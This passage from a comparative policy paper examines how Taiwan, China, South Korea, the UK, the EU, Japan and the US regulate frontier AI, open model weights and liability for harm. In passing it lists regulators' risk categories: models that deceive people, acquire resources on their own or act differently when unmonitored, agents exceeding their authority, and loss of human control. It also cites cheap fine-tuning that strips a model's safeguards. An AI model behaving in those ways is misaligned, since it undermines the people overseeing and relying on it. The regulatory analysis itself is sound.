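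Taiwan's AI Basic Act came into force on 14 January 2026. Li and Hsiung confirm in *AI Watch*, a tracker by the law firm White & Case, that the Act places no obligations on private companies and has no penalties of its own. It requires the Ministry of Digital Affairs to classify AI risks so that other ministries can write rules for their own industries. The ministry published its classification on 7 July 2026. According to Tseng and Cheng's *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, each ministry lists how the industries it supervises use AI, identifies risks, judges their severity and decides what to do about them.

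The Act has weak legal force, but the list of risks is ambitious. The official text, 數位發展部's *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), sets out 20 types of risk, including models that deceive people or acquire resources on their own, AI agents that exceed their authority, and companies or countries that release poorly tested systems because they are racing each other. Officials must disregard existing safeguards when judging whether a use of AI could cause serious harm, so a ministry cannot call a use low-risk merely because a law already covers it. They can then require prior approval or outside audits, or ban a use whose risks nobody can control.

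Classifying AI by industry leaves a gap for frontier models. The health ministry can write rules for AI that reads scans, and the transport ministry can write rules for self-driving cars, but no single ministry is responsible for general-purpose models. Under the framework, ministries should also weigh the downsides of not using AI, including lost opportunities and weaker services. A ministry could follow every step without requiring anything of the company that trained the model.

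### China

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which have applied since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the service to the public in mainland China. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services.

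A 2024 technical document describes the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

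The document lists 31 risks. The first group concerns political content, such as material that undermines state power, and the rest are mainly discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers. This is a demanding test of what a chatbot says, but it is not designed to assess whether the model could help someone attack a power grid or whether it behaves differently when it infers that it is not being monitored.

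Later rules follow the same pattern. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the files. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI, which mostly commits the state to supporting research, computing and training data and to improving its monitoring of risks. They also raised the largest fines for serious breaches to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. In December 2025, the regulator published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality, such as virtual companions. Under the draft, providers would have to watch for emotional dependence, remind people after two hours of continuous use that they are talking to a machine, and bring in a human if a user talks about suicide.

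Version 2.0 of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework covers catastrophic risks such as loss of human control and AI help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 are both non-binding guidance. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

The first table covers catastrophic risk only, which is why China's security assessment does not appear in it.

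| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Legal force | Models covered | What developers must or should do | Who oversees it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with a Code of Practice | Binding; signing the Code is optional | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; smaller models by designation | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
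| South Korea | AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Binding; fines on hold for at least a year | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus two other conditions | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, after an ignored order |
| United States (federal) | Executive order of June 2026; testing agreements | Voluntary | Models of participating companies | Give access before release | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None |
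| United Kingdom | Testing agreements | Voluntary | Models of participating companies | Give access for testing | AI Security Institute | None |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary | No compute threshold | Follow recommended safeguards | Cyberspace Administration and standards bodies | None |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act; guidelines for business | Statute without penalties; voluntary guidelines | No compute threshold | Cooperate with the government, follow recommended practices | Cabinet-level AI headquarters and ministries | None, though officials can disclose findings |
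| Taiwan | AI Basic Act; risk classification framework | Duties on the government only | No compute threshold | Nothing yet | National Science and Technology Council; Ministry of Digital Affairs | None |

### How well the forecasts did

The forecasts in the second table come from the earlier predictions for model developers, chip makers and adopters. Each jurisdiction is in the same group as before.

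| Jurisdiction | Forecast from industrial position | Catastrophic-risk duties | Content duties | Industrial explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developer: voluntary or light | Voluntary | A few binding federal rules on platforms | Right |
| China | Developer: voluntary or light | Voluntary | Binding and demanding | Right on catastrophic risk, wrong on content |
| South Korea | Developer: voluntary or light | Binding but very light | Binding notices and labels | Right on strictness, silent on why the duty exists |
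| Taiwan | Chip maker: moderate and binding | None | A few rules in other laws | Wrong |
| European Union | Adopter: strict if developers would stay | Binding and strict | Binding labels and notices | Right |
| Japan | Adopter: strict if developers would stay, guidance if not | Guidance | Mostly general law | Silent |
| United Kingdom | Adopter: strict if developers would stay, guidance if not | Voluntary | Binding rules on platforms | Silent |

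The explanation gives no clear forecast for Japan or the United Kingdom because it depends on whether developers would leave to avoid strict duties, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices in Tokyo and London and sell their models in both countries, which suggests they would stay. In that case, the explanation wrongly predicts strict duties in both countries. But the companies made those decisions when neither country had strict duties, and each economy is only about a fifth the size of the EU's, so leaving either would cost a developer much less than leaving the EU. If that makes the threat to leave credible, the explanation correctly predicts that neither country has strict duties.

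The European Union and South Korea impose a binding catastrophic-risk duty on model developers, and the other five jurisdictions do not. A forecaster who always answered "no" would therefore be right about five of the seven. A forecaster using the industrial explanation would be right about six if every doubtful case, including South Korea, were resolved in its favour, and about three if every doubtful case went the other way. The best result is one jurisdiction better than always answering "no". That jurisdiction is the European Union, which a forecaster using legal tradition would also have predicted correctly.

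The industrial explanation does somewhat better when duties are scored by strictness instead of legal force. The Korean duty then fits, because its tiny fine and high threshold are what one would expect from a government with model companies to protect. But a "light" duty has no precise definition, and a supporter of this explanation might have called a much larger fine light too.

Taiwan is the clearest case in which the forecast fails, although the forecast was always least reliable for chip makers. The government may be keeping rules light for model developers, before it has any, because it wants a software industry. That would make Taiwan consistent with the industrial explanation, but nearly every government, including those of the European Union, now says that it wants an AI industry, so ambition alone would predict light rules almost everywhere.

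### China regulates its own champions

Industrial strategy explains China's content rules less well than the rules of any other country that develops models. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek all have to comply with the Chinese rules, and officials must register a public chatbot before a company can launch it.

Registration adds little to the protection Chinese companies already have from foreign rivals, and they pay the whole cost of it. Supporters can argue that it does protect them, since the best-known American chatbots are missing from the Chinese market. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and the government's internet filters block ChatGPT anyway.

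The scope of the rules fits the industrial explanation better. The Interim Measures do not cover research, models used only within a company, or services not offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model of any size and sell access to it abroad without passing the content test. The government seems willing to burden its companies only where it fears losing control over public debate.

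China's older internet controls explain the core of its AI rules better than its industrial strategy does. The lack of binding duties on catastrophic risk is harder to attribute to one cause. It would follow from a wish to protect developers, but also from fear of falling behind the United States, or from having a regulator whose staff and legal powers were built around online content. China is therefore only weak evidence for the industrial explanation, even where its forecast was right.

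### South Korea has a duty that may cover nobody

South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Its 2026–2028 plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists securing its own AI models among 12 strategic areas. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, led by companies such as LG and SK Telecom, to build national models with public support.

The Basic Act is largely an industrial statute. Of the articles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 17 deal with developing AI technology and promoting the industry, including subsidies, data centres and help with exports. Ten deal with ethics and trustworthiness, and only one of these, Article 32, is about the safety of the largest models. The Act's stated purpose includes protecting human rights and dignity and strengthening national competitiveness, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework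 Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has defended the approach in almost the same terms as the industrial explanation. In September 2026 several American executives were calling for slower development of the most powerful models. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026) reported Bae's reply that a leading country adjusting its speed is very different from a country slowing down while it is still catching up. Bae also said the country needed working brakes against the risks.

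The industrial explanation accounts well for how light the Korean duty is, but less well for why the duty exists, since Japan promotes AI without one. Under the political explanation, lawmakers may have copied the European Union or wanted to reassure the public at little cost to Korean companies. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that the Act offered a basic foundation that reflected growing public concern.

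South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is in a government decree, so ministers can change it without a new statute. If a Korean company trains a model above the threshold, the industrial explanation predicts that ministers will raise it or decide that the model fails one of the other two conditions. If they apply the duty and fine a company that ignores it, the explanation will be wrong about a case that its supporters now count in its favor.

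Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would allow the state to designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors, led by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, argued that the current law has no separate safety system for high-risk models. Another would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. Others would loosen the rules, for example by dropping the labelling requirement where AI has only corrected the colours in a picture.

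### The United Kingdom is a lenient adopter

The United Kingdom's industrial position should make it one of the easier places to regulate frontier models. Most of the cost would fall on American companies, and the AI Security Institute gives the government more technical expertise than most other governments adopting AI safety provisions have. The governing Labour Party also promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models.

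진 reports that the government ruled out a law because it would probably only lose the country access to the most advanced AI. This is the risk of withdrawal in the illustrative model, stated as government policy, and it is the best evidence so far that the risk affects decisions. However, officials gave this reason for a decision they had already made. The same government also supports more data centres and has plans for reindustrialisation, so it may have wanted to avoid regulation for other reasons and chosen the argument that sounded most prudent.

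The British government has some reason to worry about how companies would respond to an AI law, because Meta and Apple delayed products in the European Union. But nearly all the leading developers signed the EU's Code of Practice and still sell their models there. A British law with the same duties would require little that these companies do not already do for the Commission, so it would give them little reason to leave a market of nearly 70 million people. A law with different tests or deadlines would cost them more.

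A British government could also lose access to AI models without passing any law. In June, for security reasons, Washington stopped foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, and British restraint in regulating AI did not protect British users. If ministers fear Washington's decisions more than developers' decisions, they are being cautious to stay on good terms with an ally. The industrial explanation would then be right about which rules the United Kingdom adopts but wrong about why, and a forecaster would learn more from relations between London and Washington than from data on where companies sell their models.

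## Rules on open model weights

When the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026, Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer worldwide. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) contrasts this with open weights, because a developer that publishes a model's weights no longer controls who uses them. Open weights therefore protect countries that buy their AI abroad from such a shutdown, but nobody can take back a dangerous release.

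Rules on open weights test the industrial explanation better than safety duties do. Almost any AI company would like lighter safety duties, but releasing weights helps some companies and costs others money.

### Who gains when a company releases its weights

Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer if the best model does it and $7 if a weaker model does it, and that running either model costs $2. These numbers are invented. If the weaker model is open, many companies can run it, and competition pushes its price down towards $2. The customer then gains $5 by using it, so the leader can charge at most $5 for the better model and earns $3 a task. In general,

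leader's margin = value of the best model − value of the best open model

If the leader's model had no alternative, the leader could charge almost $10 and earn almost $8. If the leader released its own weights, other companies would run the same model for $2, and the leader would have no margin to pay for training the next one.

A follower loses much less by releasing its weights, because it could not have charged much for a weaker model. It may also lack the chips to serve many customers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese companies struggle to serve customers while also training their next models, because American export controls limit their supply of chips. An open release lets others provide the computing power. It also attracts investors and staff, and users of Alibaba's open Qwen models may go on to buy Chinese cloud services.

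Chip makers and cloud companies benefit from open models no matter who developed them, because the price of using one mostly pays for computing and a lower price brings in more users. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry organisations asked US policymakers to support open weights. *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, lists Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Dell among the signatories. All four sell chips, computers or cloud services. OpenAI signed too, although it mainly sells access to closed models. It may have little to lose, because a company can safely give away a model that is no better than the open ones already available. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models that were weaker than GPT-5, which it launched the same week.

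The current market mostly fits this account. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models, and all four are Chinese. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it promotes as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. Amazon has two reasons to give a model away, since it trails the leading developers and has a very large cloud business.

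If governments share their companies' interests, countries that trail in AI and countries that make chips should favour open weights, and countries that lead in AI should not. But governments also have safety reasons to care about openness, which could lead to the same policies.

### Safety arguments for and against restriction

After releasing an open model, its developer cannot watch for suspicious requests, block an account or repair a faulty safeguard for all users at once, as the developer of a closed model can. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which this took ten harmful examples and cost less than 20 cents.

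How much this matters depends on what open models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin. If the estimate is right, defenders have that long to fix the weaknesses a new closed model can find before anyone can download a model that finds them too.

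Gomes argues that restricting open weights can make people less safe if governments offer no supervised alternative. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of these have the chips that AI needs. If open models disappeared, people elsewhere would keep using AI by depending on foreign companies or getting models from unofficial suppliers that no regulator can inspect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools.

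These examples show that people evade bans, but neither is about open weights. A ban on releasing a new model should be easier to enforce than a ban on chips or chatbots, because only the developer has the weights before release. Gomes's argument is stronger for models that are already public. Hugging Face hosted more than two million by 2025, and no government could recall them.

Gomes also notes that the 20-cent attack worked on a closed OpenAI model, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it. That somewhat weakens the contrast between open and closed models, but OpenAI can screen the examples customers submit or stop offering fine-tuning.

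The companies that signed the July letter add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They concede that modified copies of an open model are hard to trace.

A restriction on open weights works only if no other country releases an equally good model. Because the best open models are Chinese, a US ban would remove little from the world's supply, while a Chinese ban would remove a great deal. On safety grounds alone, the US therefore has less reason than China to restrict its own companies' releases.

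### Where the European exemption ends

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from its documentation duties, but not from its duties on copyright and training data. To qualify, a company must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company is also ineligible for the exemption if it charges for the model or forbids commercial use. Chun and colleagues explain that putting a model on a public repository does not count as charging for it.

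The exemption ends at 10²⁵ operations, above which developers of open models have the same duties as developers of closed ones.

According to Prabhakar and colleagues, DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, the model underlying R1. That is about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations at the chip speed assumed in the earlier example, which is a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence, so R1 appears to meet the conditions for the exemption. Mistral Large 2 meets neither condition, because it is above the threshold and Mistral released the weights for research only. The exemption was partly a response to lobbying on behalf of European developers, including Mistral, but it fits an important Chinese model better than it fits Mistral Large 2.

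This counts against the protectionist version of the industrial explanation. The simpler forecast, that adopters support or exempt open models, is correct below the threshold. Above it, the Act treats open and closed models equally, which does not refute the forecast as heavier duties on open models would have.

The exemption also leaves a safety gap. Someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification is significant, which the Commission judges mainly by how much computation it used. As Gomes points out, removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computation.

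### China supports open models and prepares to control them

In July 2026 President Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Webster warns against reading this as a promise, because the speech also called for security and measures against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these aims.

By then, China's commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed rules under which companies would only have to register basic open-source tools, would need a security review for more advanced ones, and could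 not publicly release the most sensitive frontier models.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that is much milder than the strictest of these ideas. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official notice, lists 23 AI technologies whose export the government would ban or restrict. It leaves out technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before transferring or licensing a listed technology abroad.

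The draft sets looser rules for new open releases than for private contracts. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said companies open-sourcing a listed technology would receive licences almost as soon as they applied. According to Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation, a company that installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would generally need an ordinary export licence. Selling access to the same model through an app or online interface would not count as exporting technology.

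A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the rules would forbid exports of large models trained on "core data", a category in Chinese security law, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data" (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to open-source their models and license them overseas.

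The draft's design suggests that security is the main reason for the controls. It makes contracts harder than open releases, the opposite of what a government would do to protect its companies' income from paid access. The proposed bans also include AI that generates malicious code, which the spokesperson said attackers could use against critical infrastructure. Reuters' sources said officials were deeply worried about Mythos.

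The industrial explanation still mostly fits China, because it predicts that a trailing developer will support open models, and the Chinese government does. But the government has also given itself a way to stop. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article, describes the draft as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, even though it is not doing so now. If Chinese models overtake American ones and the government then grants the licences slowly or rarely, that would be good evidence for the industrial explanation, provided that no serious security incident came first.

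### South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom

South Korea made openness part of its programme to build national models. The five teams the government chose in August 2025 offered to release models that other companies could use commercially. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver's team because part of its model relied on weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The government seems to value openness as a way to spread Korean technology, but it does not want its national models to depend on a competitor's open weights. South Korea's safety duty for the largest models applies to open and closed models alike.

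Japan and Taiwan also pay for open models. Japan's economy ministry has subsidised computing for model developers since 2024 through its GENIAC programme, and the National Institute of Informatics leads LLM-jp, a project that publishes weights, training data and code. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council funded TAIDE, a family of models built on Meta's open Llama models. The council released it in 2024, partly to give people an alternative to Chinese chatbots.

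Taiwan's support for open models has a clear limit. In January 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies not to use DeepSeek, whose models are cheap and run on chips that TSMC makes. A country that only wanted cheap AI and more demand for chips would have no reason to do this, but fear of China easily explains it.

The British government has done less about open weights than the others. It has not restricted them, and the AI Security Institute mainly measures what open models can do. A Meta-funded fellowship announced in 2025 places engineers in government to build tools with open models. Britain imposes no binding duties on frontier developers, so open models need no exemption.

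### The United States promotes openness while it leads

Both recent US administrations have favoured open weights, although the United States has the leading closed models and might have been expected to restrict open ones. In July 2024, under President Biden, a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them for the time being. The AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but not of open ones.

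President Trump's AI Action Plan went further in July 2025. It argued that open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It left developers to decide whether to release weights, but proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power.

The framework for testing frontier models before release, which followed the executive order of June 2026, also favours open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would not apply to them. Hess (2026) specifies in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption covers open models made by US companies. The exemption may not last, because, according to Xinhua, officials could still ask for a review if an open model's capabilities suddenly improved.

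The U.S. government is stricter about closed models than open ones. In July, officials began deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest closed models, a choice developers had previously made themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. A government trying to protect the leading developers' profits would be stricter about open models. Security can explain part of the difference, because the closed models are more capable.

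US federal support for open-weight AI is still modest. A White House list of 15 critical technologies leaves it out, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. Outside the government, the conservative Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for companies that release weights.

Washington is much less friendly to Chinese open models. Officials have considered procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using them, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on Axios reporting. By mid-October the US had no general ban and relied on limits on government purchasing, technical defences by American companies and support for American open models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

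### Testing the forecast

The table compares the earlier forecasts with what each government has done.

| Jurisdiction | Forecast from industrial position | Policy on open weights | Forecast right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leader: no support, possible restriction | Official support; American open models exempt from voluntary vetting | No |
| China | Trailing developer: funds or exempts | Near-automatic export licences for open releases; draft ban on some models | Mostly |
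| South Korea | Trailing developer: funds or exempts | Funds teams that offered open releases | Yes |
| Taiwan | Chip maker: support | Funded and released an open model | Yes |
| European Union | Adopter: support or exemptions | Partial exemption below 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| Japan | Adopter: support or exemptions | Funds developers and an open research model | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Adopter: support or exemptions | No restrictions, little active support | Partly |

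Industrial position correctly forecasts five or six of the seven cases, fewer than a forecaster would get by ignoring industry and always answering "supports open weights". The United States is the only case where industrial position predicted something unusual, and that prediction was wrong because the United States does support open weights. The earlier table of predictions listed, in advance, what would count against the explanation. American policy since 2025 fits that description, since the government of a leading country is promoting open weights while its main companies sell closed models.

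Supporters of the industrial explanation can reply that the United States also sells chips and cloud services, and wants the world to build on American models. The formula for the leader's margin strengthens this reply. Chinese companies already give away good models, which limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge. An American open model that is no better than the Chinese ones therefore reduces the American leaders' margins little further, and it can win users for American technology.

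The reply can explain either policy. It can attribute US support for open weights to the country's chip and cloud industries, and US restrictions to its leading model companies. The reply is refutable only if it includes a claim about which interest matters most.

Washington discourages the use of Chinese open models even though people can run them on Nvidia chips, so chip sales are not its main concern. It also promotes open weights, which it would not do if the profits of the leading model companies mattered most.

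The version based on making American models the world's standard does better, since it correctly predicts support for American open models and hostility to Chinese ones. It also predicts that support should grow when foreign open models improve, and the Action Plan came six months after DeepSeek released R1. However, the Biden administration had already decided against restrictions in 2024, when Meta's models were among the best open ones and China posed less of a threat. Legal tradition may explain that decision more simply, since American export law had long excluded published information. The Chinese draft contains a similar exclusion.

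Rivalry with China predicts the same American policy as the wish to set a standard. The two motives would predict different policies if a friendly country's open models became popular enough to threaten American ones. A government that wanted to set the standard would discourage those models too, while a government worried mainly about China would leave them alone. Mistral is the nearest example, and the American measures under discussion target Chinese models. But Mistral is still a small competitor, so Washington's lack of interest in it is consistent with either motive.

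## Rules on who pays for harm

Liability rules decide who pays after an AI system hurts someone, whereas safety duties and policies on open weights apply before any harm occurs. Liability rules also affect behaviour in advance, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

Liability is a useful test of the industrial explanation because someone always bears the loss. If the law exempts a model developer from liability, the loss stays with the victim or moves to the hospital or employer that used the model. In most countries the developer is foreign, while the victim, hospital and employer are local.

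### Fault, strict liability and proof

Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, a company can be liable even if it took reasonable care. A person injured by a product must still show that it was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury.

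Because the developer holds the records, the law can help victims by letting judges order the developer to hand over evidence. The law can also require judges to presume a defect unless the developer disproves it (a rebuttable presumption).

The outcome also depends on how sure a judge has to be. METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from Japan's economy ministry, has an example in which a company should have used an inspection system that finds 90 per cent of foreign objects but used one that finds 70 per cent. An object slips through and hurts someone. If the better system would catch everything the worse one catches, the chance that it would have prevented this injury is

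(0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 67 per cent

English courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, so a 67 per cent probability could be enough. Japanese courts require "a high degree of probability", so 67 per cent might not be enough without other evidence. A victim could therefore win in England but lose in Japan on the same facts, because of a difference in standards of proof that has nothing to do with AI or industry.

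A claim can reach the developer by two routes. The victim can sue the hospital, which then tries to recover the money from its software supplier under their contract, and the supplier does the same to the developer. Contracts often cap or exclude such claims. The victim can also sue the developer directly, but then has to prove something about a company they have never dealt with.

### A medical assistant in three legal systems

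Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant from a local software company, which built it on a foreign developer's general-purpose model. A doctor asks the assistant for a dose, and it suggests ten times the right amount. The doctor prescribes it without checking, and the patient's kidneys fail.

In the European Union, the patient could sue the software company without proving carelessness, because the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* adds that victims gain access to evidence, and that courts can presume a defect or its link to the injury. The patient could also sue the model developer as the maker of a defective component. The developer would probably reply that its general-purpose model was not defective and that the software company should not have let it recommend doses.

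In England, the hospital would probably pay. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, on how existing law applies to AI. Hospitals cannot pass on their duty to treat patients safely, so a hospital is likely to be liable even if it used the AI carefully. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce also thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee. Most British hospitals are public, so taxpayers would bear the loss unless the hospital could recover it from its supplier.

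In Japan, the patient would have to show that the doctor was careless, which should be easy here, and the hospital would be liable as the employer. In a similar case in METI's guidance, a lawyer relies on court rulings that an AI invented. The lawyer is very likely to be liable, and the model's developer is not, if it clearly explained the model's limits.

| Legal system | Patient's easiest claim | What the patient must prove | Chance of reaching the model developer |
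|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, new rules | Against the software company | Defect, injury and the link between them, with help from presumptions | Fair, if the model itself was defective |
| England | Against the hospital | That the AI caused harm during the hospital's treatment | Low |
| Japan | Against the doctor and hospital | Carelessness by the doctor | Low, if the developer explained the limits |

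If the same model ran inside an infusion pump that gave the overdose by itself, the patient could sue under strict product liability in all three places, because a pump is a physical product.

### Where each government should want the bill to go

Let D be the damages, u the share that the law places on developers, and d the share of developers' costs that falls on home companies, as in the illustrative model. Local users pay the rest. The loss that stays in the country is then

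home loss = D × (1 − u + ud)

Making developers pay for all the harm can cut the loss from D to 0.1D for an adopter with d = 0.1, but only to 0.8D for a developer country with d = 0.8.

So a developer country has no reason to limit liability unless its government cares more about developers than about the people who use their models. If the government gives home developers an extra weight λ, their part of the loss counts as ud(1 + λ). Making developers pay then looks worse than making users pay when

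λ > (1 − d) / d

The right-hand side is 0.25 for the developer country and 9 for the adopter. A developer country will protect its companies if it favours them even a little, whereas an adopter would have to value its few developers' money more than ten times as highly as its users' money. The industrial explanation therefore predicts that adopters shift liability to foreign developers, while developer countries shift it to users or limit it.

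Two things weaken the prediction. Developers can raise their prices to cover expected claims, so hospitals in the adopting country would pay anyway. Courts also normally apply the law of the country where the harm happened, so an American limit on liability would do little to protect American companies sued in Tokyo or Berlin.

### The European Union kept one reform and dropped the other

The European Commission proposed two liability laws in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. One of them, the revised Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024 and replaces a 1985 directive. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, which notes that a correction to the text settled the exact date.

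The date applies across the Union, but victims will depend on national laws. A directive requires governments to write its rules into their own law, and a victim generally cannot use it against a private company until they have done so. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third of member states had published draft laws by June. Models already on the market stay under the old rules, though this will matter less as developers replace them.

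The directive mostly fits the prediction based on industrial strategy, because most of the large models that Europeans use are American or Chinese. But it applies equally to every European software company, and these far outnumber European model developers, so protecting local industry would be an odd reason to adopt it.

The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* describes its main tools, which were court orders for AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the AI caused the harm. The proposal mattered most for losses that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool because of her ethnicity has no physical injury, but the proposal would have made it easier for her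 to sue, as Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* points out.

In February 2025, just after Vice President Vance's Paris speech, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. It did so that October. But Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the proposal was in trouble before the speech. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a parliamentary committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. Technology companies were also asking for simpler rules.

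The proposal would have made it easier to sue both foreign AI developers and the European employers and banks that use AI. Under the simplest version of the industrial explanation, an adopter should have kept it because it helped citizens sue foreign developers. But withdrawing it also protected local employers and banks, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of which interest won.

### Local users pay in Japan and the United Kingdom

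Japan's guidance, which METI published in April 2026, creates no new rules and does not bind judges. It separates AI that assists a person's decision from AI that replaces it. Someone who uses assistive AI must take as much care as they would without it, and the developer's main job is to explain the system's limits. In one precedent behind this approach, a driver followed a car navigation system onto a narrow road and scratched the car. The court held that the driver, not the manufacturer, should have judged whether the road was safe.

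If an AI makes decisions in place of a person, nobody checks each output, so the company using it must instead set up and run the whole process carefully. The developer has stronger duties to make the system safe, which shifts some responsibility from the company using the AI to the developer. An AI qualifies for this treatment only if it brings benefits that human review would prevent and performs at least about as well as a reasonable person. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) thinks few systems qualify so far.

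Japanese strict liability covers only physical goods, so it applies to AI in a robot but not to a chatbot. Japan's rules are nearly the opposite of what the industrial explanation predicted for a country that adopts AI. METI's motive was still economic, because companies had hesitated to develop or adopt AI while liability was unclear. A government that wants companies to use AI may care more about predictable rules than about who pays, and the formula above does not account for this.

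METI's guidance still offers victims some help, because the ministry thinks judges could presume negligence in exceptional AI cases. Japanese judges have sometimes done so in medical and pollution cases when one side held all the evidence. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has also studied the new European directive.

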